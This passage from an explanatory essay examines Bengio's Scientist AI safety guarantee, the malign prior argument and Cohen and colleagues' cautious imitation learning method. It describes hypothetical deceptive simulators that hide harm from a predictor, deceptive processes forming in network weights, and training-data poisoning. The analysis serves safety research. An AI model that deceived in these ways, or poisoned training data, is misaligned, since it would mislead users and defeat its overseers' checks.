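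The simulators of the malign prior argument could be harder to find. In this design, a causal model is a program that determines whether each statement is true. A program that contains simulators could set both "releasing this answer will cause harm" and "hidden agents control these data" to false. If such a program dominated the posterior, the simulators would look harmless on every question, and a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would pass on their deception.

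The theorem would not cover this case, because it classifies predictors as dangerous using the posterior's estimate of harm. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the posterior and that the posterior may miss a hazard. They rely on the prior to keep such programs rare, arguing that most causal models lack the coordinated structure that a difficult harmful plan requires. But the malign prior argument is about the total weight of these programs, and a few short ones could outweigh many harmless long ones. Their reply therefore works against deceivers that the posterior represents as harmful, but it doesn't settle the older dispute about simulators.

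A deceptive process might also develop in the network's weights without being part of the posterior. The predictor's answers would then differ from the posterior's, which is the case the bound addresses. The Explainer could expose such a process if it affected the stated reasons for an answer. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network may contain beliefs it can't express in words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of extracting them.

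### Objections to the design

The safety argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the data, or engineered the prior, to make the posterior itself harmful. Rewriting documents as claims attributed to their sources gives some protection against planted documents. Forty papers planted under one name would enter the dataset as forty claims by that author, and the predictor could weigh the possibility that the author is building a reputation against the possibility that the author is honest. But Bengio and colleagues don't rule out attacks that distort the training data as a whole or corrupt the rewriting software.

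*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that an earlier guarantee by Bengio and others assumes the true theory is among the system's hypotheses. Checking that assumption would require showing that the system's world model is good enough to predict harm, which is roughly what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The 2026 paper makes a similar assumption, and defends it by allowing causal models of any length, so that every scientific theory can be among them. This is reasonable for an ideal posterior, but a network of limited size can't represent all those models.

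*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises more practical objections to the 2025 version of the proposal. If someone asks how to cure cancer, an accurate answer might involve building a dangerous AI agent. The guardrail should withhold such an answer, provided it estimates harm well.

Another objection in the essay is that a system may be unable to learn causes without acting in the world. The causal hierarchy theorem supports this objection when the data contain only observations, but a research archive also reports other people's experiments. A third objection is that training on human text brings back the danger of a model that plays malicious characters. The rewriting addresses this by teaching the predictor that someone wrote a threat, instead of teaching it to write one, though only experiments can show how well this works.

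In an interview with Rob Wiblin in April 2026, Bengio said the predictor could also run an agent. The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely, then choose accordingly. Because it would look for the most favourable prediction, it might find the rare cases in which the predictor is badly wrong. Wiblin also reports critics' concern that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions.

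The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves tests of its main assumptions to later work. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. Metales and colleagues' small models made no use of a note that several reports shared one source, so recording where a claim came from helps only if the model uses that record. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls.

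### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

The earlier guarantee by Bengio and others used a more cautious guardrail. According to *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, it rejected an action if the most pessimistic plausible theory predicted too much harm. In the second row of the table, this guardrail would withhold the answer as long as the deceiver counted as plausible. But every author could be a patient deceiver, so if that possibility always counted as plausible, the guardrail would withhold almost every answer.

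*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) deals with this problem by letting an imitator ask for help from the person it is learning to copy, the demonstrator. The imitator assigns a probability to each hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves, and at each step it sets aside the least probable hypotheses. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives that action. When the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

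| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 60% | 40% |
| Second hypothesis | 30% | 70% |
| Imitator acts alone | 30% | 40% |

In this invented case, the imitator asks for help 30% of the time. If the first hypothesis is true, B happens 52% of the time, including when the demonstrator acts, instead of 40%, which is 1.3 times as often. In general, as long as the true hypothesis remains in the set, no action becomes more likely by a factor of more than one plus the probability of asking, so the imitator never causes an action that the demonstrator would never take.

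A malign hypothesis can therefore make the imitator ask more questions, but can't make it do anything the true hypothesis rules out. In the earlier example, a hypothesis with simulators was 50 bits ahead of the plain explanation, so the plain explanation had slightly less than a quadrillionth of its weight. The imitator would still be safe if it kept every hypothesis with at least a tenth of a quadrillionth of the leading hypotheses' weight, because it would then keep the plain explanation.

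The imitator keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all likelier ones, where α is a fixed number. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α / w. For example, if w is one in 1,000 and α is one in 100,000, that chance is at most 1%.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that questions become rare. If one cubes the probability of asking at each step and adds up the results for all time, the expected total is at most

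number of actions × (24 / w + 12) / α³

Reducing α tenfold makes losing the truth ten times less likely but raises this limit a thousandfold. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better limit is possible.

In a test of the method, an imitator copied a simulated travel agent who chooses the kind of restaurant that each of three fussy clients should visit. The imitator had roughly half a million hypotheses about the agent's choices. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,300 of which involved a request, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

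This is far better than the theorem guarantees. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10^50 for this example, although the total could not exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asked at every step. The theorem shows that asking eventually becomes rare, but its limit is too high to indicate when.

The method also needs the demonstrator's true behaviour to be among the hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, because any computer model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. Choosing α requires an estimate of w, and they have no general advice on how to get one.

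### Nobody to ask

A hypothetical expert can't answer questions, so the user could instead choose a living mathematician as the demonstrator, and she would write the next line of the proof whenever the imitator asked. But the guarantee keeps events unlikely if they would have been unlikely with her in charge, including good ones. If she would almost certainly fail to prove the theorem, the guarantee gives no reason to expect that the imitator will prove it.

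If the demonstrator is instead the unknown author of the opening pages, nobody can tell which hypothesis is true, and the author may be a deceiver. In that case, the imitator would be safe only in the sense that it did what the deceiver might have done.

The disagreements could still be useful. Suppose the leading hypotheses include an honest expert and a deceiver who would both write the same first 40 pages of a proof. On page 41, the expert would prove a lemma and the deceiver would state a false one. A system that stopped there would show the user which step to examine. A mathematician or proof checker might be able to check that step without being able to write the whole proof. If nobody can check it, the system has no safe way to continue.
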